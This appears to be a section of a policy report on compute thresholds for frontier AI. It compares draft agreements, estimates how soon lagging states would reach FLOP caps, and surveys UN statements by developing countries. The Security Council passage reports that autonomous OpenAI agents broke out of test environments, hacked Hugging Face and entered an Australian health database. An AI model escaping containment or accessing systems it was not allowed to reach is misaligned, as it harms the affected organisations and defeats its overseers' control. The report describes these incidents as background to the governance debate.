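*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a policy paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, would leave nearly all of this to national governments. It compares AI with banking after the 2008 financial crisis, when countries agreed on common standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system. The binding rules would cover loss of control over the most advanced AI and its misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. They would apply only to systems trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP that also showed capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art.

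The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, also favours this range and considers it achievable if governments review it as algorithms improve, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Sundeep Waslekar, the group's president, said at the July launch of its report that countries could agree on the number, according to ICT4Peace.

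At first, these rules would bind a few frontier developers and nobody in a typical lagging state. The second condition, on capability, could matter even more later, once newcomers can afford runs of that size. If a Brazilian company reached 10^27 FLOP long after the leaders, with a model no better than their old ones, the model would not be well beyond the state of the art, so the rule would not cover it. Stauffacher does not make this argument, and one weakness is that a model with an old level of ability may still be dangerous. The paper also leaves open whether crossing the threshold would bring a reporting duty, a licence or a ban.

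The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has a co-chair from a developing country, would review the threshold at regular intervals. But the Panel's mandate is non-prescriptive, so someone else would have to decide on any change. The paper proposes no voting rule for that decision, and it has no clauses on the custody of chips or on countries that refuse to join.

Stauffacher's draft offers lagging states much more than the other drafts do. Stauffacher thinks most countries will reject binding rules if the leaders seem to be stopping others from catching up, and wants access negotiated together with the limits, as in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Countries would get help to adapt open models to their own languages, laws and farming. They would pool computing in regional centres, and development banks would pay for open models that anyone could use. Stauffacher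 asks for this access to be "real, funded, and early", but the paper gives no sums or schedule, so a government could not yet hold anyone to the offer.

The paper also favours spreading computing out, while the low-threshold drafts would concentrate it in fewer places. Stauffacher cites the June 2026 strikes on large data centres in the Gulf, which disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries outside the fighting. A small state that moved its chips to a shared facility abroad could face the same risk, though the low-threshold drafts do not require it to move them abroad.

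### A limit on how companies divide their compute

A proposal from November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would have AI companies disclose how they use their computing, with an independent auditor checking the figures. Companies would also move much of that computing from research on more capable models to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. The proposal sets no limit on the size of a training run. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping the research share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year.

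A state with no AI companies would have nothing to do under this plan. If the cap ever applied to newcomers, though, it would suit established companies better, because a start-up in Lagos with no customers yet would have little use for the other 85%. The plan is meant to be temporary, and Larsen and Dean would use the year gained to put a more durable policy in place. They suggest two, one of which is the institute's agreement. A lagging state might object strongly to that later policy even if it had no objection to this plan.

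### Which drafts the charge fits

The low-threshold drafts would immediately impose requirements on laboratories in poor countries, but would also do the most to stop the AI leaders from pulling further ahead. The high-threshold proposal would require almost nothing of poor countries and, unless it turns out to include a ban, would let the leaders continue advancing. Governments that fear foreign inspectors will prefer the high threshold, but those worried about falling further behind every year have some reason to prefer the low one.

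Part of the contrast comes from the difficulty of finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Enforcing a high threshold mainly means watching large sites, most of them in the leading countries. As the threshold falls, inspectors have to check smaller and more ordinary buildings everywhere, including in countries that could never come near the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse the effects on national sovereignty.

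The gap in training compute would also differ between the proposals. If a company's largest model used 10^26 FLOP, the institute's cap would let the company keep a model trained with 100 times as much compute as a newcomer could lawfully use. Under Miotti and Wasil's treaty, the company would have to give that model up. Stauffacher's proposal doesn't set a ratio, so the gap could widen or close depending on money and skill.

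The charge of locking in dependency therefore applies most strongly to Scher and colleagues' agreement. Two governments would decide who may train, who may buy chips and when the rules change, and a member that left would lose its hardware. The version on If Anyone Builds It has the same thresholds without the two-power council, so the two governments' control comes from a choice about voting, not from the thresholds. The drafters could also pay for registration in poor countries, or let small clusters register later, without raising the cap. The limits on chip sales and efficiency research would be much harder to relax, because a low cap depends on them.

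| | Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It | Stauffacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; safeguards from 10^21 | Ban above 10^24; approval from 10^22 | Same as Scher and colleagues | 10^26 to 10^27 plus exceptional capability; duties not specified |
| Bound on the first day | Frontier companies, and anyone using models above 10^21 | Frontier companies, and any owner of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Same as Scher and colleagues | A few frontier developers |
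| Who changes the number | Members review it yearly; a future agency adjusts it | The United States and China, by consensus | Majority of a 15-seat council, ten of them elected | The UN Scientific Panel reviews it; no rule for deciding |
| Who holds the chips | Owners, who report large concentrations | Owners, inside monitored facilities; the council may be able to switch chips off | Owners, inside monitored facilities | Not addressed; favours regional centres |
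| What a lagging state receives | A good-faith promise to spread benefits | Permission to buy and use chips | The same, plus a vote and voluntary aid | Help with open models, shared computing and development finance, without sums |
| If it stays out | No trade penalty | Almost no chip purchases; sanctions or force if it appears to seek superintelligence | Same as Scher and colleagues | Not addressed |

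## Measured compute and the arithmetic of who is bound, and when

The caps in the draft agreements differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Whether any of them binds a given state depends on how many AI chips someone there can use for one training run. Nobody keeps a worldwide register of chips, so researchers estimate where they are from cloud companies' websites, news about large data centres, customs records and chip makers' sales. Each method misses something. AI chips appear fairly widespread when researchers count only the places that have them, but estimates of computing power put most of it in the United States.

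### Countries that host AI chips

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, surveys the websites and customer pages of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, as of October 2023. It records 187 cloud regions, which are groups of linked data centres near one city, and the Nvidia chips customers could rent in each, then sorts countries by the best chip on offer. The Compute North is the 17 countries and territories where customers could rent the A100 or the newer H100, which suit training. The Compute South is another 13, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, where customers could rent nothing newer than the V100 of 2017, which is good enough to run finished models. All other countries fall into the Compute Desert.

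This method counts cloud regions and ignores how many chips each one has. India is classed as part of the North because one of its nine regions offered A100s, perhaps only a few of them. Cloud companies keep these numbers secret, and none of the ten experts the researchers interviewed would give any. The experts agreed that American regions probably held more of each type of chip, so a count of chips would make the gap look wider. The census also left out Google's own AI chips, private clusters and government supercomputers.

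A newer Oxford census adds three European cloud companies. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the researchers found AI chips in 132 of 225 cloud regions, in 33 countries, and 24 of those countries had chips suited to training. In South America only Brazil had any, and in Africa only South Africa. Argentina, Chile and Peru all had V100s in 2023, so either the companies have since retired those chips or the researchers have stopped counting them. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) reports 32 host countries and puts Africa and Latin America together at 3% of the world's AI compute, but doesn't explain how the 3% was calculated.

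### Shares of the world's computing power

Cloud regions are a crude measure, and two other methods try to add up computing power directly. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, in *GPU Clusters*, collect public reports of individual AI clusters, which are groups of chips wired to work together, and estimate the power of each. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the recorded computing power and China had 15%. Epoch AI describes the role of Germany, Japan and France as marginal. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance, though Pilz and colleagues think the overall distribution is broadly representative. The Federal Reserve (2026) advises reading the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

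The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July, a few days before the Geneva Dialogue. It estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. These shares match the cluster dataset so closely that the Panel is probably repeating the same estimate, so governments should not treat them as a second measurement. The Panel also reports that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Its members come from every UN region and include Americans and Chinese, which should make the figures easier for delegates to accept. The Panel's next annual report is due before the New York session in May 2027.

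The newest figures for each country's share of AI compute come from customs records. Almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, a late step in manufacturing, so trade data can give a fairly good picture of where new ones end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, rich and poor. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The same report puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18% by number, well above its share of computing power, because many of its chips are weaker.

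Customs records are a poor guide to where smuggled chips end up. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Counting imports could therefore credit Malaysia with computing power that is now in China. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, measured by peak speed, were smuggled to China through 2025. This uncertainty considerably affects estimates of China's total, but it matters little to the position of a state with a few hundred chips.

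### From chips to FLOP

National shares have to become training runs before anyone can compare them with a threshold. An H100-class chip performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose that they achieve 35% of that speed. This is an assumption, and a well-run cluster may do better. Ninety days contain 90 × 24 × 3,600 = 7,776,000 seconds. One chip working for 90 days therefore yields:

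10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP

Dividing a threshold by this figure gives the number of chips needed to reach it in 90 days. Buying sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100-class chips for 90 days | Price of the chips | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 4 | $0.1 million | A quarter of a 16-chip university cluster |
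| 10^24 | 370 | $12 million | About 1% of India's public pool, on the higher count |
| 10^25 | 3,700 | $115 million | About a tenth of that pool |
| 10^26 | 37,000 | $1.1 billion | Nearly the whole pool |
| 10^27 | 370,000 | $11 billion | Less than Anthropic had at one Indiana campus at the end of 2025 |

At 35% of full speed, sixteen chips produce about 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days, so a good university cluster would pass 10^22 in about three weeks.

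The prices overstate the cost of a single run, because the owner can use the chips for years afterwards. Renting 370 chips for three months is much cheaper than buying them, which is roughly why a run of 10^24 FLOP can cost only about a million dollars. Developers can also train for longer than 90 days. One prepared to train for a year would need about 9,000 chips to reach 10^26 FLOP, although its model would be more dated when finished. A rule that counts chips can therefore apply to different developers than a rule that counts FLOP.

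### National pools on this scale

Published counts of India's public pool of GPUs, the type of chip used for most AI training, disagree. Brookings gives about 18,000. *Reference Note*, a personal web page by Cheruvettolil, gives 38,000 and credits the Indian government's press office. The pool may have grown between the two counts, but the higher figure needs confirmation from the government itself. If all 38,000 were H100s and ran as one job for 90 days, they would perform about 10^26 FLOP, and 18,000 would perform about half that.

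India could not reach 10^26 FLOP in one training run with a shared pool of mixed chips. The chips in a run each do part of the work and have to exchange results before each new step, so the slowest chip sets the pace. Spreading them across buildings or cities slows the run further, because the links between sites are usually much slower than those inside a cluster. The pool is also meant to serve many users at once, with subsidised access for startups, researchers and universities, and one enormous run would leave no room for the others. A developer allotted a tenth of the higher count, all H100s in one place, could reach about 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is a better estimate of the pool's largest run than 10^26, though it is still only an estimate.

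Private clusters could change India's position faster than the public pool does. Epoch AI's 2025 list of planned clusters includes a Reliance Industries site at Jamnagar, in Gujarat, with the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s planned for 2027. If built, it could train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP in three days and 10^27 in a month. The list also includes the first phase of Humain, a Saudi project, with 18,000 newer Nvidia chips equivalent to about 45,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in under 90 days. Both were announced plans, and Epoch AI based many of its estimates on the stated electricity supply and a guessed completion date.

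Africa and Latin America have far less compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. If Brookings' 3% applies to that total, the two regions together have about 480,000, while OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million. The Brookings and Epoch figures may not measure the same thing, so the 480,000 is informative only as an order of magnitude.

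China's total compute is not much larger than OpenAI's. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000, would be about a third of Chinese compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. But whether a threshold binds a country usually depends more on its largest single cluster than on its total compute. A threshold at 10^26 FLOP would bind Chinese companies immediately, because some of them can use tens of thousands of chips for one training run.

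### When a growing state reaches a fixed threshold

Let C be the largest training run a state can do now, g the factor by which that grows each year, and T the threshold. After t years the largest run is C × g^t. Setting that equal to T and solving for t gives:

t = ln(T/C) / ln(g)

A state that can put 500 H100-class chips on one run has a C of about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, T/C is about 73, so if C doubles every year, the state would reach the threshold in ln(73)/ln(2) ≈ 6.2 years. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would already stop its largest run.

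| Threshold (FLOP) | Largest run grows 1.5-fold a year | Doubles | Grows 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Already over | Already over | Already over |
| 10^25 | 4.9 years | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 10^26 | 10.6 years | 6.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 10^27 | 16.3 years | 9.5 years | 5.5 years |

World AI computing capacity has the fastest growth rate in the table. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth in new supply has slowed somewhat, and You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Even a state that doubles its compute every year may therefore be losing share.

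Doubling is also expensive to sustain. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. To double its compute annually, a government would have to raise its spending by about 54% a year, and its budget would be roughly fourteen times the starting level by the time it reached 10^26. With a flat budget, compute would grow by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, and the 500-chip state would need more than 16 years to get there. The formula fits poor states worst if they get their chips through one large donation or loan, because their compute won't grow smoothly.

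Errors in the starting point, C, have a modest effect on the date. If g is 2, an error of a factor of two in C moves the date by one year, and a factor of ten moves it by a little over three. India could reach 10^26 FLOP immediately if its public pool worked as one cluster, or in about 3.3 years if its largest run is 10^25 FLOP and doubles annually. Errors in g have a larger effect, especially when growth is slow, and g is hard to estimate because nobody can forecast a national budget ten years ahead.

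### Better algorithms move the date

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and thinks the true rate may be higher. Suppose the estimate is right. The 500-chip state's largest run doubles in size each year, so with the threefold gain in efficiency, the compute that today's methods would need to match it grows sixfold a year.

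Companies have published little about the training compute of their leading models since early 2025, so 10^27 FLOP serves here as a round figure for today's frontier. The state's largest run is about 735 times smaller. If that gap closes sixfold a year, the state could match the ability of today's best models in 3.7 years (log 735 / log 6). Its largest run would then be about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, well below a threshold of 10^26, so it would not need anyone's permission. If the compute needed fell only 1.5-fold a year, catching up would take six years and the run would still be just under the threshold.

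But the state would only reach the leaders' 2026 ability in the middle of 2030, and the leaders would have advanced by then. If their largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year while the state's only double, the ratio between them rises from 735 to over 9,000 in those 3.7 years. The leaders would also benefit from better algorithms.

The estimate's main weakness for lagging states is that it describes progress across the field, and some of the best techniques may stay inside the companies that found them. A ministry with 500 chips and few experienced engineers would progress more slowly than average. But it would start from whatever open-weight models were available, which could put it ahead of this estimate.

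Regulators might lower the threshold to keep up with better algorithms. The formula can handle this if h stands for the factor by which the threshold changes each year:

t = ln(T/C) / ln(g/h)

A fixed threshold has h = 1. If regulators cut the threshold to a third of its level every year, h is 1/3, and the 500-chip state reaches it after only 2.4 years, with a run of about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. If they tie it to the leaders' largest runs, which grow about fourfold a year, h is 4, and a state that doubles its compute each year never reaches it. The updating rule could therefore matter more to this state than whether the threshold starts at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP.

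### Chips, control and dependency

These figures are good evidence of which states a threshold would bind, and roughly when, but much weaker evidence that a threshold creates dependency. The United States acquired about three-quarters of the world's AI compute when no international limit on training was in force, so such a limit cannot have caused the present concentration.

Counting the chips on a country's territory also doesn't show who controls them. A more recent Oxford paper, whose abstract appears in a Chinese repost as *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), distinguishes between how much AI compute a country hosts, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips. ITPro reports that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries both host AI data centres and have domestic companies running them, though the census misses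 smaller local providers. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Ownership doesn't show who uses the compute, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use.

The United Arab Emirates is an extreme case. Epoch AI lists a campus planned in Abu Dhabi for 2030 with very roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, about as many as chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The Emirati company G42 would build and run it with several American companies. The country would rank very high in any count by territory, but whether its government could train a model there against Washington's wishes would depend on contracts and export licences. Liu and Turobov (2026) argue more generally, in *AI supply chain country report*, that neither activity on a country's territory nor ownership by its companies establishes government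 control by itself. The two measures can also differ. Swiss companies, for example, hold nine recorded positions in the AI supply chain, while activity on Swiss soil accounts for only one. Vietnam has four positions on its territory and one held by its firms.

A country with few chips may still be able to build AI capacity. The UN Panel's second thematic brief, as reported in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), lists routes besides frontier models, including adapting open-weight models on rented compute with local data. The *Preliminary Report* notes that a developer cannot revoke access to a model people have already downloaded, and that sensitive data can stay in the country. But users can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can no longer see or stop misuse.

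The Panel still thinks compute matters, and warns that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. It expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models. It argues that wider access to compute would make lagging countries less dependent and weaken suppliers' power to coerce them by threatening to withdraw it. That is a reasonable inference from the distribution of chips, but the distribution alone doesn't establish it.

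A government could measure its dependency directly by listing the public services that run on AI, identifying which ones a foreign supplier could shut off, and testing how long each would take to move to a model running on local machines. If the courts could move in a week and the hospitals would need two years, those results would show negotiators what they have to protect better than the country's share of world compute would.

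## What governments have said at the UN about limits on frontier AI

Governments have said a lot about AI at the UN since 2024 but have rarely mentioned compute thresholds. Lagging states mostly ask for money, computing power and a part in writing the rules. In September 2026 some of them also took positions on slowing or controlling frontier AI, and they disagreed with one another. None of the governments quoted below named an amount of training compute.

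### Resolutions and votes since 2024

The General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI in 2024, one drafted by the United States and the other by China, the leading AI powers. The American text, adopted in March with more than 120 co-sponsors, encourages safe and trustworthy AI for development and calls on states to stop using systems that they cannot operate in line with human rights law. The Chinese text, adopted in July with more than 140 co-sponsors, is about helping developing countries with skills and infrastructure. It also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which reads like a complaint about American export controls on chips.

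The General Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote. They leave out military AI, set no limit on training and, like other Assembly resolutions of this kind, are only recommendations. At least 67 of the UN's 193 member states must have co-sponsored both, so co-sponsorship is a poor guide to which side a government is on.

In September 2024 all 193 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to closer cooperation on AI (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). In August 2025 they adopted the resolution that set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, again without a vote. The United Nations lists the development of safe AI and the compatibility of different approaches to governing it among the Dialogue's topics. Delegates could raise training limits under either topic but are not required to.

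The Assembly did vote in February 2026, appointing the Panel's members by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Group of 77 welcomed the proposed list and said it had always wanted a transparent selection with a balance of regions. Paraguay belongs to the group, and so must some of the roughly 70 states that cast no vote. Even on a body that can only assess research, the group's members did not all vote in line with its joint statement.

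### The joint statements of the G77 and China

The Group of 77 has made three statements this year on the substance of the Global Dialogue. In January, it asked for finance, technology transfer and international frameworks that let developing countries "establish and scale their own AI capabilities". A government could cite those words against a cap, because a cap stops its companies from scaling beyond a certain point, but it would struggle to cite them against a reporting duty.

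In April the Group of 77 commented on the draft agenda and named topics it found missing or underplayed. These included finance, data centres' use of energy, water and minerals, AI's effect on jobs, and the effect of "unilateral coercive measures" on developing countries' ability to build AI. The UN uses that term for sanctions and similar restrictions that states impose on others without a Security Council decision. This request comes closer to the subject of limits than any other the group has made this year, but it concerns restrictions that one country places on another. A threshold agreed jointly would be different, at least for the states that signed it.

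The group also asked for travel support and for sessions not to overlap, because many of its delegations are small. This matters for thresholds because negotiators would have to settle technical points, such as how much later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A mission with a handful of diplomats for the whole UN agenda can't easily spare one to master such details.

At the Geneva Dialogue in July, the Group of 77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It wanted capacity-building to become a permanent part of international cooperation, supported by voluntary finance. It proposed to judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain knowledge, infrastructure, money and technology. It also predicted that the next divide would be over the capacity to develop and govern AI, not just access to it. On that view, a state that could rent any model but could not build or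 adapt one would still be behind.

On safety, the group called transparency, accountability, human oversight and safeguards against discrimination essential, and said countries need concrete support to put them into practice. It also asked twice for "policy space", meaning a government's freedom to choose its own policies. Any binding limit reduces that freedom, so a delegate could cite the phrase to argue against a cap, although the group did not.

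None of the three statements contains the word "threshold", "frontier" or "licence". "Limit" occurs once, in the April complaint that overlapping meetings could limit small delegations' participation. The July statement mentions computing power as something a few countries have and the rest lack. I would not read much into the absence of thresholds, because nobody had asked the group to take a position on a specific one, and the heads of several leading AI companies did not publicly support pacing until around September.

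The G77's foreign ministers met in New York on 25 September. In their *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), they claimed to represent two thirds of the world's nations and complained that the unfair trading, financial and technological systems that led to the group's founding still exist. That complaint is much older than frontier AI and helps explain why the group treats AI as a development question first.

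The summary by the Geneva meeting's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, is no more specific about limits. Besides the gaps in computing power, UN ODET's digest lists three areas of emerging agreement: that AI can do much for development if countries build capacity as well as gain access; that human rights, above all the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life; and that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

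The last point would support a shared website as much as an international limit. CADE reports that more than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers, and that some called for more investment in computing power. At a meeting that large, a topic probably gets into a list of agreements only if hardly anyone objects. The absence of training limits from the list is therefore evidence that delegations had not agreed on them, but very little evidence of how many wanted them.

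### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate in September, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a blog post from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. In July, autonomous OpenAI agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. France, which held the Security Council presidency in September, called a ministerial meeting for the 23rd. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

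Four people from outside government briefed the Council: Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, and the company heads Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI. Since the Panel may not prescribe policy, he was presumably giving a personal view. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and a fast system for reporting incidents. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to test frontier models.

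The governments' replies are clearest in Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, said that AI should develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks, and urged states to write rules together within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted governments to ensure AI is safe and AI companies are transparent. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. Russia's deputy ambassador accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to choose its own controls.

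Kratsios also warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. The same week, President Trump dismissed worries about AI risk as a "hoax", according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dunya News. The United States does not oppose every agreement, since the Center also mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Washington seems to object mainly to a worldwide body with authority over AI.

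China took nearly the opposite position. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security, and The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarizes this as a call for shared global governance. Such governance need not include limits on training, so a government can call for it and still refuse a cap on its own companies.

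The United States and Russia can each veto a Security Council resolution, and both rejected internationally set controls. So the Council could not impose a compute threshold at present, even if every lagging state wanted one. Lagging states have therefore never had to choose between accepting a threshold and blocking one, which makes it easier for them to be vague about their position.

### Pakistan accepts pacing on a condition

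Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, gave the most developed answer from a lagging state. He took the calls to pace frontier AI seriously but told the Council that "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) gives the fullest account of the speech. It dates the speech to 24 September, probably because of the time difference, since the meeting took place in New York on the 23rd.

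Dar argued that if a few set the pace of the frontier while restrictions hold others back, existing divides will widen, and a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of exclusion. This sums up the charge against thresholds, covering both the gap between countries and who writes the rules. Dar did not reject the purpose of a limit. According to Geo News, the minister wanted humans to stay in control of the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, and said that decisions about risks that everyone bears "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

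Scher and colleagues' draft meets this condition least well of the draft agreements, because it would let two governments set the pace and hold everyone else back. Stauffacher's threshold is so high that it would be years before it restricted anyone in Pakistan. Dar asked for inclusive forums with universal participation under the UN. The closest draft to this is the one on If Anyone Builds It, which gives every member a vote.

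Pakistan has fairly consistently asked the Security Council for limits on AI. In September 2025 its defence minister said that AI must not become a tool of coercion or "technological monopoly" and called for a ban on applications without meaningful human control, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025). In November 2026 its envoy asked for guardrails against an AI arms race, as Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026) reports. Much of this concerns weapons. The envoy said that nuclear decisions must stay in human hands and that today's wars had become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting. Pakistan's support for restraint may therefore rest more on fear of a military rival than on worry about runaway models, and a compute threshold for civilian training runs might not address that fear.

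### Nigeria, India and Argentina resist

The other speeches from the General Debate are in Jahangir and Hendrix's collection, which covers eleven governments outside the Western AI powers and China. Three of the eleven pushed back against limits, each for a different reason.

Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said in a speech he delivered for President Bola Tinubu, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Shettima granted that people could use AI to wage war, but he weighed that against its uses in health care, education, farming and government. He rejected an approach that begins with risk but didn't name any rule that Nigeria would refuse. A threshold that bound only a few foreign companies would do little harm to Nigerian hospitals and farmers, as long as it left them the models they use.

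India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, asserted each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem by developing its own models, in line with its national goals. Taken literally, this rules out a cap on training and any licence that a foreign authority could refuse, but it leaves room for a duty to report. A year earlier, in a statement to the UN Security Council published as *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'* (George, 2025), the Indian diplomat Sibi George had said that states should not stigmatise technologies or restrict access to them for development, though he supported collective efforts to regulate military AI.

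India has more reason than most countries to care about the wording, because the cluster planned at Jamnagar could take an Indian company past even a high threshold. Nigeria is unlikely to reach such a threshold for many years. So when the two countries take similar positions on limits, India may be protecting its own plans, and Nigeria may be arguing from principle.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed regulation in general. He said that giving governments control over AI innovation means giving some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". Argentina promises not to regulate in advance, and offers limited liability to companies that use AI agents. Milei's objection resembles Pakistan's complaint about gatekeeping, but Pakistan wants a wider forum for making rules, while Argentina wants fewer rules. Both countries belong to the G77, which helps to explain why the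 group's joint texts stay general.

### Demands for a part in writing the rules

Other governments accepted the idea of rules and wanted a part in writing them. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every state should have had the chance to shape the rules on AI because it will affect them all. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, made a similar argument for Africa. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye went furthest and asked for a UN convention on AI, which would be a binding treaty. None of the three said what the rules should contain.

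At the Council, the Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries could not be reduced to "mere users" of technologies designed elsewhere, as Dunya News reports, and should not simply receive standards they had little part in making. Her complaint applies to today's market as much as to any future licence system. In the General Debate, the country's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed the Global Dialogue and a proposed capacity-building fund, and warned against an "intelligence divide".

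Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, also spoke of an AI divide and asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. I can find no view for or against limits in his remarks, so Bangladesh's position is unclear.

These governments have some reason to think that others will write the rules without them. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, leaders at the summit of advanced economies that France hosted this summer committed to moving towards a harmonised framework on child safety among their own countries. France brought in India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners. Britain, which takes over the G20 next year, wants the group to produce a single set of global AI principles and standards, and Barbados has no seat there. A small group like these could agree on a training threshold long before the General Assembly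 did.

### The Call for Control and its signatories

The governments that went furthest towards a threshold did so outside the UN's formal meetings. On 21 September Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed it, alongside Australia, Canada, eleven European countries and the European Commission. The presidents of Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed personally.

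In the text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published, the signatories ask companies to adopt safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluators. They ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. They also want to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

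Crossing the threshold would thus trigger a meeting, which is milder than a licence or a cap. The meeting requirement implies some kind of reporting duty, since states could hardly meet about a model that nobody had told them about. The text does not specify what the states could do once they had met.

Using a capability threshold instead of a compute threshold would also change which developers a rule covers. A latecomer that catches up through better algorithms could stay below a fixed compute threshold, but a threshold based on what the model can do would catch it. This suits anyone worried about danger, but it removes the room that a compute threshold would leave the latecomer. The promise of trusted evaluation in all regions is important because if only American and British laboratories can run the tests, they will in effect decide when a Kenyan model has crossed the threshold.

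Signing committed these governments to very little, since the text is not binding and uses only the verb "explore" for the new institution. Still, a president who thought that any limit on frontier AI was a plot against poor countries would hardly have signed. Three days after South Africa's president signed, its foreign minister asked for an African role in shaping the rules, so the government evidently sees no conflict between supporting controls on AI and wanting a say in them.

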